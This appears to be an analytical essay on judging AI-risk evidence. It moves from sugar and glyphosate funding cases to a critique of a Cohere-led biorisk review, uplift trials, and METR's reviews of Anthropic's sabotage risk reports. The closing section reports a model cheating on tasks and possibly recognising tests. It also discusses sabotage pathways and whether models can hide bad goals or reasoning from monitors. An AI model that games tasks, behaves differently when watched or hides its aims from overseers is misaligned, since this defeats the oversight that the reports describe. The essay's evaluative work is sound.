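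According to Kearns and colleagues, the Harvard researchers used a double standard when they criticised population studies, experiments and research on biological mechanisms linking sugar to heart disease. *In defense of sugar*, a study of the industry's later publicity, similarly says the review stressed the uncertainty of the evidence on sugar while overstating the certainty of the evidence on saturated fat. Readers can look for a double standard by checking whether the objections to one side's studies also apply to the other side's. Readers in 1967 had less reason to check because they did not know that the sugar industry had paid for the review.

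It is less clear whether the money caused the double standard. David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, who study the history of public health, argued in 2018 that there was "no 'smoking gun'" (reported in CUNY SPH, *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat*, 2018). Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that scientists should apply objective criteria whatever they already believe, and that Hegsted's willingness to publish findings unfavourable to his meat and dairy sponsors was irrelevant to whether this review was biased.

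In a response printed with that letter, Johns and Oppenheimer pointed out that the Harvard group had just completed a major study with support from the dairy industry. The study confirmed the researchers' longstanding view that saturated fat was the main dietary risk and that sugar had little effect. This finding was bad news for the dairy industry, and it drew the sugar industry's attention to the group. Johns and Oppenheimer see no evidence that the review would have been different without the sugar money.

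The two sides are partly answering different questions. Kearns and colleagues ask whether the review treated the evidence fairly, while Johns and Oppenheimer ask what its authors would have written without the foundation's involvement. Even if the foundation just chose researchers who already agreed with it, readers needed to know who had set the review's objective.

### Citing old results for new models

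Unlike sugar, AI models change a lot between one study and the next. A developer may replace a model before anyone publishes an experiment on it, and reviewers may go on citing that experiment for years. The sentence "a randomised experiment found no significant uplift" stays true, but in a discussion of the latest models it gives readers the impression that somebody has tested those models. Citing Peppin and colleagues' 2024 review as evidence about the models of 2026 would mislead readers in the same way.

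Reviews that apply old test results to newer models tend to be too reassuring when models are improving. If an early model helped novices, a more capable successor probably could too, unless its developer had added safeguards. But if the early model did not help them, the successor still might. Readers can look for the name of the model and the date of the test. When a review says only that "AI" or "language models" failed at something, readers have to open the original study to find out which model failed.

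### Repeating a claim: the amyloid network

Authors can also make a claim look well supported by citing one another. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this process for a claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped 675 citations between them.

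He compared how often ten papers reporting relevant experiments were cited. Four papers, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and the other six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments. In three of the other six papers, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the others, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

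Greenberg found major technical weaknesses in the four popular papers, which lacked figures for how many fibres were affected, so their quality doesn't justify the extra citations. Later authors ignored the critical findings, although nobody had published a rebuttal of them. Two of the neglected papers even came from the laboratory that produced the popular ones. Its researchers never cited one of those two again, although they cited other experiments on the subject 104 times.

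Review articles did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another. Of roughly 220,000 paths, 63% went through a single review and 95% went through four reviews by one research group. None of the four contained new data on the claim. The number of paths is a poor measure of how many scientists believed the claim, because each new paper adds every chain behind the papers it cites. But a newcomer who started with a recent review would very probably have found the supportive experiments and missed the others.

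Greenberg then simulated a literature in which authors who made the claim also cited the equivalent critical evidence available to them. He measured each paper's authority by a method similar to the one search engines use to rank web pages. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers joined the supportive ones as authorities. So selective citation was enough to explain the claim's apparent standing, although Greenberg did no experiments to test whether it was true.

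Some authors went further and misreported what they cited. One experiment found no β amyloid, and none of the protein from which it forms, in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Authors also stated as fact the hypothesis that the protein builds up before other damage appears. Of the 37 citations given for statements about this timing, nine led to papers that did not address it. Readers can catch these errors by opening the cited paper, but checking each citation won't reveal the experiments that everyone left out.

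All of this happened without a company defending a product, though the researchers did have something to gain. Greenberg found biased or distorted citations in eight of nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health funded. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports similar mutual citation among 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. An article questioning whether the operation worked received only two citations in that network.

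If a system card, a policy paper and a literature review all cite RAND's experiment on planning biological attacks, a reader may think that three sources agree, even though there is only one experiment. A reader can check for this by following each citation back to the data.

### Concluding more than the results allow

Suppose 20 people attempt a dangerous task with a model's help and another 20 attempt it without. Six people with the model succeed, compared with four without it. A reviewer can accurately report that the difference is not statistically significant. But the approximate 95% confidence interval for the model's effect runs from a 17-point fall in the success rate to a 37-point rise, so the experiment does not support the conclusion that the model makes no difference.

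Readers can usually spot this kind of overstatement, because the middle of a review may still contain a careful account of the results even when the summary is too confident. "No study has found" can become "there is no" within a few pages. Authors can continue to overstate their results in this way when they describe their work to journalists after publication.

Critics of the sugar industry may themselves have misled people without saying anything false. In their 2018 letter, Kearns and colleagues denied having concluded that the Harvard review "meaningfully shaped the course of dietary science and policy". Johns and Oppenheimer answered by quoting press coverage, including a remark that the review had helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". Kearns and colleagues' paper had claimed only that sponsorship of the review and other evidence suggested a long history of industry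 influence. Many people probably encountered only the stronger claim in the press.

### Hiding who wrote the text: glyphosate

In 2000 the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology published a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. Its three named authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, were scientists from outside Monsanto, the company that developed Roundup. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans".

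A lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public in 2017. In one, an employee suggested keeping down the cost of a new paper by having Monsanto write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes report in Undark (2025) that Monsanto denies its employees largely wrote the 2000 review, but they call the evidence overwhelming.

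The journal retracted the review in November 2025. Its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, cited the apparent contributions of uncredited Monsanto employees. The authors may also have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto, according to the retraction notice as quoted by Nestle (2026). Van den Berg also objected to the choice of evidence. *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, quotes him as writing that the authors had relied solely on Monsanto's unpublished studies and ignored other long-term research on toxicity and cancer.

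The original readers' only clue was in the acknowledgements, where the authors thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments" and named staff who had provided scientific support. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says this appropriately disclosed the company's involvement. It did disclose that Monsanto had helped, but few readers would take it to mean that Monsanto's employees had written the text, especially when the byline listed three other people.

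After the disclosure in court, researchers and policymakers went on citing the paper without criticism, and it had 614 citations by the time it was retracted. Van den Berg told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him directly until Kaurov and Oreskes did in 2025. He acknowledged that the journal could have retracted the paper in 2017.

More than 60 scientists have asked the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the editor found no scientific flaw. They say that the original authors had disclosed the limits on their access to data, and that regulators and expert panels who had all the data later reached similar conclusions. They also say that earlier investigations found the ghostwriting claims lacking. New York Medical College, where Williams worked,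 reported in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that he broke its policy on ghostwriting.

Several of these critics work for chemical companies or consultancies. Another, Helmut Greim, is an author of one of two other glyphosate papers that a publisher is investigating, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Their strongest point, that a ghostwritten review can reach the right answer, is still fair. But readers relied on the review partly because they thought outsiders had written it, and later agreement among regulators doesn't make that belief true.

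Hidden authorship leaves almost no trace in the text. When a paper vaguely thanks a company's staff, readers have reason to ask who wrote the first draft, but plenty of honest papers do the same. In a report by the news agency AFP, carried by TerraDaily, Stanford researcher John Ioannidis said that papers with hidden authors are very difficult to find without going deep into litigation.

### Intention, compression and bias

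A reviewer who knows of a good study and omits it because of its result is selecting deliberately. Another might omit the same study because there are 40 to cover in four pages, which is honest if the reviewer chooses by something other than the findings, such as size or quality. A third, surprised by the result, might look much harder for flaws and sincerely conclude that the study is weak, without realizing that this is bias.

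The three reviewers could print identical lists of references. In the ten-study example, the reviewer who cited three null results and one positive may have read all ten studies and discarded six, or may have copied the four from an earlier review and never heard of the rest. Greenberg thinks many authors in his network were in this last position, because no review article mentioned the critical experiments. The laboratory that stopped citing its own inconvenient paper must have known about it, but he says even this may have been innocent, because researchers often have nothing further to write about a negative result.

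Drafts, search records and correspondence can show what a reviewer knew and who made the decisions. The Monsanto email is unusually direct evidence of this kind. The sugar documents are less conclusive, because they show the foundation's role but not what the Harvard researchers would have written without its money. Omissions that all favour one side are good evidence of bias, but they don't show whether the reviewer was dishonest or sincerely held strong opinions.

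Readers who only want to know how dangerous a model is often don't need to know whether a reviewer left out a study on purpose, since the omission distorts the evidence either way. Anyone accusing the reviewer of misconduct does need to know, and could start by sending the reviewer the missing study. The reviewer can then add it if they overlooked it, or explain why they had good reason to leave it out.

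## How do you check a literature review on AI risk?

Outsiders can find most of these distortions in an afternoon with a search engine. The procedure has nine steps and works equally well on reassuring and alarming reviews.

1. Write down the main claim in one sentence, with its date, the models it covers and the people who might misuse them.
2. Look up each author's employer and other ties, and find the funding statement. Ask which conclusion would suit each payer.
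3. Find the databases, search terms, dates and rules for including studies. If the authors give none, work out from the reference list where they probably looked.
4. Build a comparison list of studies from reviews by other people, preferably people with different interests.
5. Find the studies that the review left out and that were available at the time. Ask which way each result points and whether it would change the conclusion.
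6. Open the studies that matter most to the conclusion, and compare their results with the reviewers' wording.
7. Put the same questions to every study, including those with welcome results.
8. Look for newer evidence, and note which models the researchers tested.
9. Write a verdict on what the evidence supported when the review appeared and what it supports now.

A reader with only half an hour should do steps 1, 6 and 8.

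### Four checklists from medicine

Medical researchers have formal tools for parts of this job.

| Tool | What it is for | Main questions | Most useful part for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA 2020 | Telling reviewers what to report (27 items) | Where, when and with what terms did they search? How many studies did they exclude, and why? Who paid? | The full search, and the studies that nearly qualified |
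| AMSTAR 2 | Rating confidence in a systematic review (16 items, seven of them critical) | Did the reviewers fix their methods in advance, justify exclusions and allow for flaws in the studies? | The funding of every study in the review |
| ROBIS | Judging whether a review's methods could have biased it | Could the inclusion rules, search, appraisal or synthesis have skewed the findings? | Whether the reviewers stressed results because they were statistically significant |
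| GRADE | Rating certainty about each outcome, from high to very low | How far do flawed, inconsistent, indirect, imprecise or unpublished results reduce confidence? | Indirectness |

PRISMA covers only reporting, so a review can comply with every item and still be biased. AMSTAR 2 sets a higher standard, and a review with more than one critical flaw is rated "critically low". Almost every narrative review would get that rating, because it has no published plan or list of excluded studies. Since most AI risk reviews are narrative, AMSTAR 2 can't distinguish careful reviews from careless ones. Its questions about pooling data also rarely apply, because AI experiments differ too much to combine.

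ROBIS suits AI better because readers can use it to judge how the reviewers' choices could have affected the answer, even when the reviewers followed no formal method. GRADE's idea of indirect evidence is also useful. An experiment is indirect evidence if its participants, product or outcome differ from the ones that matter. For example, a study of students writing plans with a 2023 model is indirect on all three counts as evidence about skilled attackers working in a laboratory with a 2026 model.

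All four tools work badly in some common situations. Much AI research appears as preprints (papers posted before peer review), blog posts and system cards. Admitting only journal articles would exclude most of the evidence, but authors can revise these other documents without much notice, so readers should record which version they checked.

Developers also describe tests without publishing the questions, scores or number of participants, so nobody can rate the methods. GRADE users can lower their confidence if they suspect that unfavourable results went unpublished. In medicine, they can count the missing trials because researchers register most trials before starting them, but AI developers have no such register. Finally, a thorough systematic review can take more than a year, by which time developers have usually replaced the models it covers.

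### The Cohere-led review's claim, and Cohere's use of it

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* is a good test of the procedure because it is short and influential, and has both industry and academic authors. Peppin and colleagues asked whether the public evidence justified the attention governments and developers were giving to AI-assisted biological attacks. They considered two ways AI might add to the danger. People might use a language model to gather information and plan, or use specialised tools trained on biological data to design something harmful. They concluded in the abstract that current models of both kinds "do not pose an immediate risk".

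That claim dates from December 2024. The evidence on language models comes from four studies, and the three that name their models tested GPT-4, some of its contemporaries and Claude 3. Peppin and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about future models, and that dismissing the possibility of danger "would be irresponsible". They only briefly discuss whether AI could coach people through laboratory work, because few studies had examined it.

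The reviewers' claims vary in strength. They write that the literature doesn't support the idea that language models can significantly increase the risk. Elsewhere they write that access to the models "does not meaningfully increase the risk", and that models without specialised biological data or abilities are "unlikely to present risk". A shortage of good studies justifies only the first claim, and the reviewers themselves describe the research as immature and often speculative.

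Ten weeks after the review appeared, Cohere published a safety policy, partly to meet a commitment developers had made at a summit in Seoul. Other developers' policies included capability thresholds for biological weapons. In its own policy, Cohere (2025) said it concentrated on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and linked to the review beside a passage calling research on catastrophic risks immature. When it announced the policy, the company said it was "not focused on speculative risks".

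Cohere went further than the review in two respects. First, it wrote that existing research "does not systematically compare LLMs to other information access tools, such as the internet", although the review's table lists three of the four studies as including an internet comparison. Second, Peppin and colleagues urge researchers to keep assessing each new generation of models, but Cohere's "bright line" for releasing a model is that it performs no worse than its predecessor in the company's tests of performance and safety, so a model that had become much better at biology could pass.

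### The authors and their sources

Of the four industry authors, Nick Frosst has the clearest financial interest, because he co-founded Cohere. Peppin and colleagues advise researchers to focus on models built for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models", which suits Cohere and Mistral because both sell general-purpose language models. The advice may be sound, but a reader should want better evidence for it than for a recommendation that would cost the authors' employers money.

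Other people involved had different leanings. Stephen Casper, who also signed the review, argued soon afterwards that governments should not wait for strong evidence before regulating AI. The authors also thank Richard Moulange for comments. He had co-written a report, which the review cites, warning that language models might considerably help malicious users.

Comparing two versions of the paper by Peppin and colleagues reveals a discrepancy in the disclosures. The January 2025 version attaches a footnote about the European Union's code of practice to Anka Reuel and Rishi Bommasani, while the conference version attaches it to Reuel and Sara Hooker, who worked at the AI developer Cohere. The code concerns how developers comply with the EU's AI law, so it matters whether a developer's employee was involved, but readers can't tell from the paper which version is right.

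The paper describes no search and never claims to be a systematic review, although *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a critical essay from 2026, calls it one. The paper's reference list does suggest that the authors looked beyond journals, because it includes testimony to the US Senate, think-tank reports and system cards.

A comparison list for this subject could draw on these works:

- *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which distinguishes language models from biological design tools in much the same way.
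- Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), on turning tests of ability into estimates of risk.
- The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), on a discussion held with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI.
- The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of researchers under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

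Bommasani, Casper and Sayash Kapoor worked on both the Bengio-led International AI Safety Report and the Cohere-led review, so agreement between the two would be weaker confirmation than it looks. The reviews use different sources mainly because they were written at different times. The International AI Safety Report could draw on tests in which models outperformed experts in virology and laboratory troubleshooting, most of which did not exist in December 2024.

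The same is true of experiments with human participants. By mid-2026, a reader could find at least nine trials comparing people who had a language model with people who did not, but seven were newer than the review. The review's table includes the other two, by RAND and OpenAI, but leaves out a trial that Meta described in its July 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. Meta found no significant uplift, so including the trial would have helped the review's case.

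The January 2025 version also leaves out three older works. Gopal and colleagues (2023) reported that people could cheaply strip the safeguards from a downloadable model, which would then give out dangerous information. That omission is awkward because Cohere and Mistral both publish downloadable models. But the experiment had no group using only the internet, so it couldn't measure uplift. LAB-Bench (2024) tests how well models answer questions about biology research, with no human users. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* would have supported the reviewers, since it describes the risks as "still largely speculative". None of these works would have overturned the conclusion.

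### Opening the citations

The citations have more serious problems, the worst of which concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. SecureBio, a nonprofit, developed the test with support from an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. Götting and colleagues, who designed the test, found that leading models outperformed expert virologists on it.

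In the conference version, Peppin and colleagues cite this test as one possible way to study whether AI can help with laboratory work, but they leave out its result. The test appeared only two months before the conference, so they may have added the citation in a hurry. Even so, the citation comes in a passage about how little evidence there was, and the result they left out was part of that evidence.

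The reviewers also apply old findings to newer tools. To illustrate the limits of AI in biology, they quote a 2023 article's claim that programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cannot account for "the binding of ions, other ligands or other proteins". AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in May 2024, predicts such interactions. The reviewers cite the AlphaFold 3 paper in the same section but don't mention that it makes part of the quotation out of date.

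Peppin and colleagues include a table of the skills and equipment that people need for various kinds of laboratory work. According to its caption, AI biological tools do not overcome these barriers. They adapted the table from a 2018 report by the US National Academies, which was published too early to include tests of the tools of 2024.

They also write that, by some estimates, access to the necessary skills and materials is "limited to only 30,000 people globally". One of their sources is Senate testimony by the biologist Kevin Esvelt. He warned in its title of agents "as lethal as nuclear devices", so he probably did not intend the number to be reassuring.

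One of the three citations for the review's claim that mainly states and sophisticated users could misuse biological tools leads to a paper on Aya Expanse, Cohere's family of multilingual language models. This is probably a referencing mistake, although it appears in both the January version and the published one. It wastes readers' time but does no other harm. The other four problems all make the danger look smaller.

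### Holding every study to one standard

The only plainly alarming study in the review's table is by Soice and colleagues (2023), who had 9 to 12 students use language models to plan an attack. Peppin and colleagues object, fairly, that nobody did the same task with the internet alone. But the reassuring studies have weaknesses too. RAND scored plans written by teams, so its 45 participants produced far fewer than 45 independent results. The teams also used public models, which often refused to help.

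OpenAI randomly assigned its 100 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the model raised experts' scores by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25. Peppin and colleagues correctly report that OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift, but they don't give the size or direction of the differences. The ROBIS question about significance is meant to detect this kind of reporting.

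The table's caption wrongly states that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. The row for Claude 3 lists the significance as unclear, since Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" without the details needed to judge its significance. Three of the four studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, which the reviewers acknowledge as a weakness.

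Under GRADE, the RAND and OpenAI experiments would start with a high rating because the researchers assigned participants at random. They would lose marks for imprecision, and for indirectness because writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out. A fair rater would probably have low certainty about whether GPT-4-generation models gave meaningful help.

The review's conclusion begins with Carl Sagan's line that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI makes attacks more likely. A government considering a cheap precaution against a catastrophe could reasonably put the burden on the other side.

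### The Hong trial and its opposite readings

Peppin and colleagues wanted studies that went beyond access to information. The largest public one is Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that modelled a virology workflow. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers). The other 76 had only the internet. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

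The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it, compared with five without. Yet people could quote the trial to support either side of the argument about AI risk without misreporting any numbers.

| An accurate quotation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| 5.2% of people with AI completed the core sequence, against 6.6% without | Only nine people finished, so the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 |
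| AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task | Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, and its interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect |
| 79.7% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% without | These are only the 128 people who attended regularly; among all 153, the rates were 68.8% and 55.3% |
| More people with AI completed 21 of 22 monitored steps | People who get further do not necessarily finish |

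The registered outcome deserves the most weight, because the researchers could not choose it to fit the data. But it can't show that AI made no difference, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. By a standard calculation, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if completion in the AI group reached about 20%, triple the rate in the other group.

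The favourable result for growing cells is also weaker than it looks. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement, so their p-value of 0.025 for regular attenders would be about 0.05 in the more common two-sided test. They also tested several tasks, which made a striking result more likely to occur by chance.

The transcripts partly explain why AI did not help more. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues summarise this fairly in their abstract, writing that AI did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures but was associated with a "modest performance benefit", and quoting only half of that sentence misleads readers.

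Other people's descriptions of the trial can also contain small errors. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a generally careful commentary, describes the participants as 153 undergraduates, but about a fifth were not undergraduates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecast for completion with AI was 27%, but the actual figure was 5%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, came closer than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028.

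Developers probably helped to pay for the trial. The Frontier Model Forum announced that it and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit, were funding a large laboratory study of novices with the same two-group design and laboratory safety level as the Hong trial. The announcement does not name Active Site, which ran the Hong trial, but the descriptions match closely. If they are the same study, its funders' backers include the three companies whose models the participants used.

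An independent board was to check that study's results for security risks, and its review would determine whether and when they were published. This is a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can't assume every such study will appear. Registration in advance and blind assessment protect the Hong trial against much of the bias a funder might introduce, but not against selective quotation afterwards.

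The language models in the trial are also more than a year old. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and a baseline for later comparisons. When a developer cites the trial, readers should check whether the developer gives the date of the models and the width of the interval, and mentions that the participants were novices.

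### Evidence since the review

Researchers have found much more uplift on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The model users were about four times as accurate (interval roughly 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat trained experts on several tests, according to Scale Labs' *LLM Novice Uplift*. Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, so its ties need the same scrutiny as Cohere's.

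Anthropic's own trials of written planning, which outsiders can't repeat, support the same conclusion. *How to solve AI biosecurity* cites the company's May 2025 finding that Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53, which contributed to its decision to apply stronger safeguards. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

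Laboratory evidence remains thin. Besides the Hong trial, there is a study by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), which tested ten novices and found no significant difference. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of experts, or a large trial of novices using 2026 models. These gaps are serious because experts could act on good advice that beginners would not know how to use. Still, Peppin and colleagues stressed that information is only one of several barriers, and the contrast between the written and laboratory results supports their point.

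The review is weaker on the speed of change. *How to solve AI biosecurity* objects that developers' own assessments made it out of date within months, and notes that by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to its high-risk level. The reviewers' best defence is that they wrote only about current models. That defence works for December 2024, but in the conference version of June 2025, Peppin and colleagues acknowledged that an OpenAI system had reached the company's medium threshold and still kept the same sentence about "current" models in the abstract.

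Their forecast that biological tools would improve more slowly than other kinds of AI also looks doubtful. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes an "accelerating pace" of breakthroughs, although the Forum's members have a commercial interest in making the technology sound impressive. Faster progress in biology doesn't by itself show that the tools have made attacks easier.

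Other authors have begun to cite the review inaccurately. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) fairly contrasts it with work predicting significant uplift, but also attributes to it the view that today's biological tools are "highly capable". Peppin and colleagues wrote in the review that the tools "still underperform in unexpected ways".

### The verdict

Peppin and colleagues were right in December 2024 that public studies had not shown language models to be much more useful than the internet for planning a biological attack. They had found nearly all the trials that could have answered the question. They went too far in concluding that the models posed no immediate risk, because a few small studies could not rule out a moderate effect. Their case on biological tools was weaker because it relied on older technology and general arguments about how hard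 the work is.

The errors that affect the argument mostly favour Cohere's position, but there are too few to show that money or employment was the cause, especially since most of the authors worked outside the industry. The review is still worth citing for the state of the evidence in 2024 and its advice on designing better experiments, but not as evidence about newer models.

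## Do developers' risk reports support their own conclusions?

Readers can look up most of the studies behind a literature review, but to check a risk report they depend largely on outside reviewers such as METR, which has seen some of Anthropic's unpublished evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk in all four reviews described here, but it was much more critical of the reasoning behind those ratings.

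### From test results to a level of risk

An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires. AI developers have no record of AI catastrophes to estimate from, so they argue by elimination. They list the ways a model could contribute to a disaster and give reasons why each is unlikely.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report followed this pattern. It covered nine routes to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic called these routes risk pathways. In one, the model would undermine AI safety research, and in another it would distort decisions inside a government. Anthropic listed the factors that made each pathway less likely and estimated their strength.

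Anthropic also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4 that counted against all nine pathways. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises them, the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

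To support these claims, Anthropic tested what the model could do and examined how it behaved, both in staged situations and in ordinary use. Its researchers also trained some models to misbehave to see whether auditors would notice. They compared the new model with earlier ones and described the safeguards around it. Staff surveys become important when a test is saturated, meaning models score so highly on it that it no longer shows how capable they are.

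Several claims together give less protection if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three claims has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a catastrophe requires all three to be wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000 if the errors are independent, but one in ten if the same undetected problem would cause all of them. Several of METR's criticisms concern problems that could affect more than one claim, especially the possibility that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

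### METR's three ratings

METR picks out the main claims in a risk report and rates each on three criteria. For adequacy of information, it considers whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily fill. For analytical rigour, it considers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer's confidence matches the evidence. The agreement rating reflects whether METR thinks the claim is well supported, from the report "or from other sources", so METR can agree with a claim because of evidence that isn't in the report.

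The first two ratings have three grades. "Sufficient" means METR found no problems or only minor ones. The middle grade, which METR called "non-critical" in 2025 and "significant issue(s)" in 2026, is for problems that create real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's key conclusion. METR reserves "critical" for flaws that make it significantly disagree with that conclusion, and gave no critical grades in its first three reviews.

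Under these definitions, an argument with a serious hole gets the middle grade if METR has other grounds for believing the conclusion, but could get "critical" if METR has none. In METR's tables, the main conclusions of the March 2026 report and the May 2026 case have the same grades: significant issues with rigour, sufficient information, and agreement. The tables don't show that METR called several parts of the argument weak in March but judged the report's evidence inadequate in May.

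| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | Evidence that carried most weight | METR's view of the claim | METR's view of the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Tests of ability and behaviour | Agreed | Good enough overall, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | The same, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests of behaviour, and a small staff survey | Agreed | Several parts weak |
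| May 2026 | Risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causes a catastrophe by automating research is very low | A survey of 16 staff | Agreed | Inadequate |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low, and AI has not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research | Internal measures of research speed | Agreed that risk was low; thought the warning threshold had plausibly been crossed | The public wording told readers less than the private figures |

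### October 2025: the pilot report

The pilot received the most favourable of METR's reviews. METR agreed with Anthropic about all nine pathways and thought the evidence for the most important parts of the argument was rigorous enough to support the conclusion.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about whether bad aims in Opus 4 would have been detectable. Opus 4 writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relied partly on people and software reading that text. Anthropic thought that if the model had bad aims, it would very probably have left signs of them. METR thought this was too confident, and similarly doubted that Anthropic could rule out that the model recognised when it was being tested. METR still considered a serious problem unlikely because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

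One of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake. METR had sent the company a checklist of assumptions that its own judgement would depend on, including that training had not made the model's written reasoning misleading. Anthropic first indicated that any training pressure on that reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A member of the public reading the earlier draft could not have discovered the error.

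METR also complained that Anthropic had not ranked its evidence, so readers could not tell which results would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently and which were just encouraging. For instance, Anthropic had mentioned that users could easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules, as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought this barely relevant to the model's reliability. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or tampering with training data, since that depends on the company's own precautions.

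An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The published version lists nine minor and three significant, partly because Anthropic rewrote its own report during the two-month review. The favourable verdict therefore applies to a document that METR had helped to improve. METR could not directly check the company's estimates of how much computing power each model had used, and it managed to interview only one employee to test the checklist answers. That employee's account broadly matched those answers.

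### March 2026: a more capable model and the same rating

Anthropic gave the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating, "very low but not negligible". METR agreed again but had more reservations. It now fully agreed about five of the eight pathways and mostly agreed about the other three. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four general claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment.

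METR had two major objections. The first was that Anthropic's behavioural tests might not be sensitive enough. Opus 4.6 sometimes cheated on tasks, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more undetected misbehaviour. Anthropic had also relied on artificial scenarios without examining in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial.

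The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of Opus 4.6's abilities. For Opus 4, the company could point to tasks the model failed, but for Opus 4.6 its main evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new abilities. METR wanted more predictions that could turn out to be false, such as which long tasks the model could finish.

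Private information made METR less worried about some points and more worried about others. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR at first thought Anthropic had not explained this scan well enough, but rated the issue as less severe after Anthropic told it more. The scan had failed on 4% of the exercises, and staff had done a basic check that these did not look worse than the rest.

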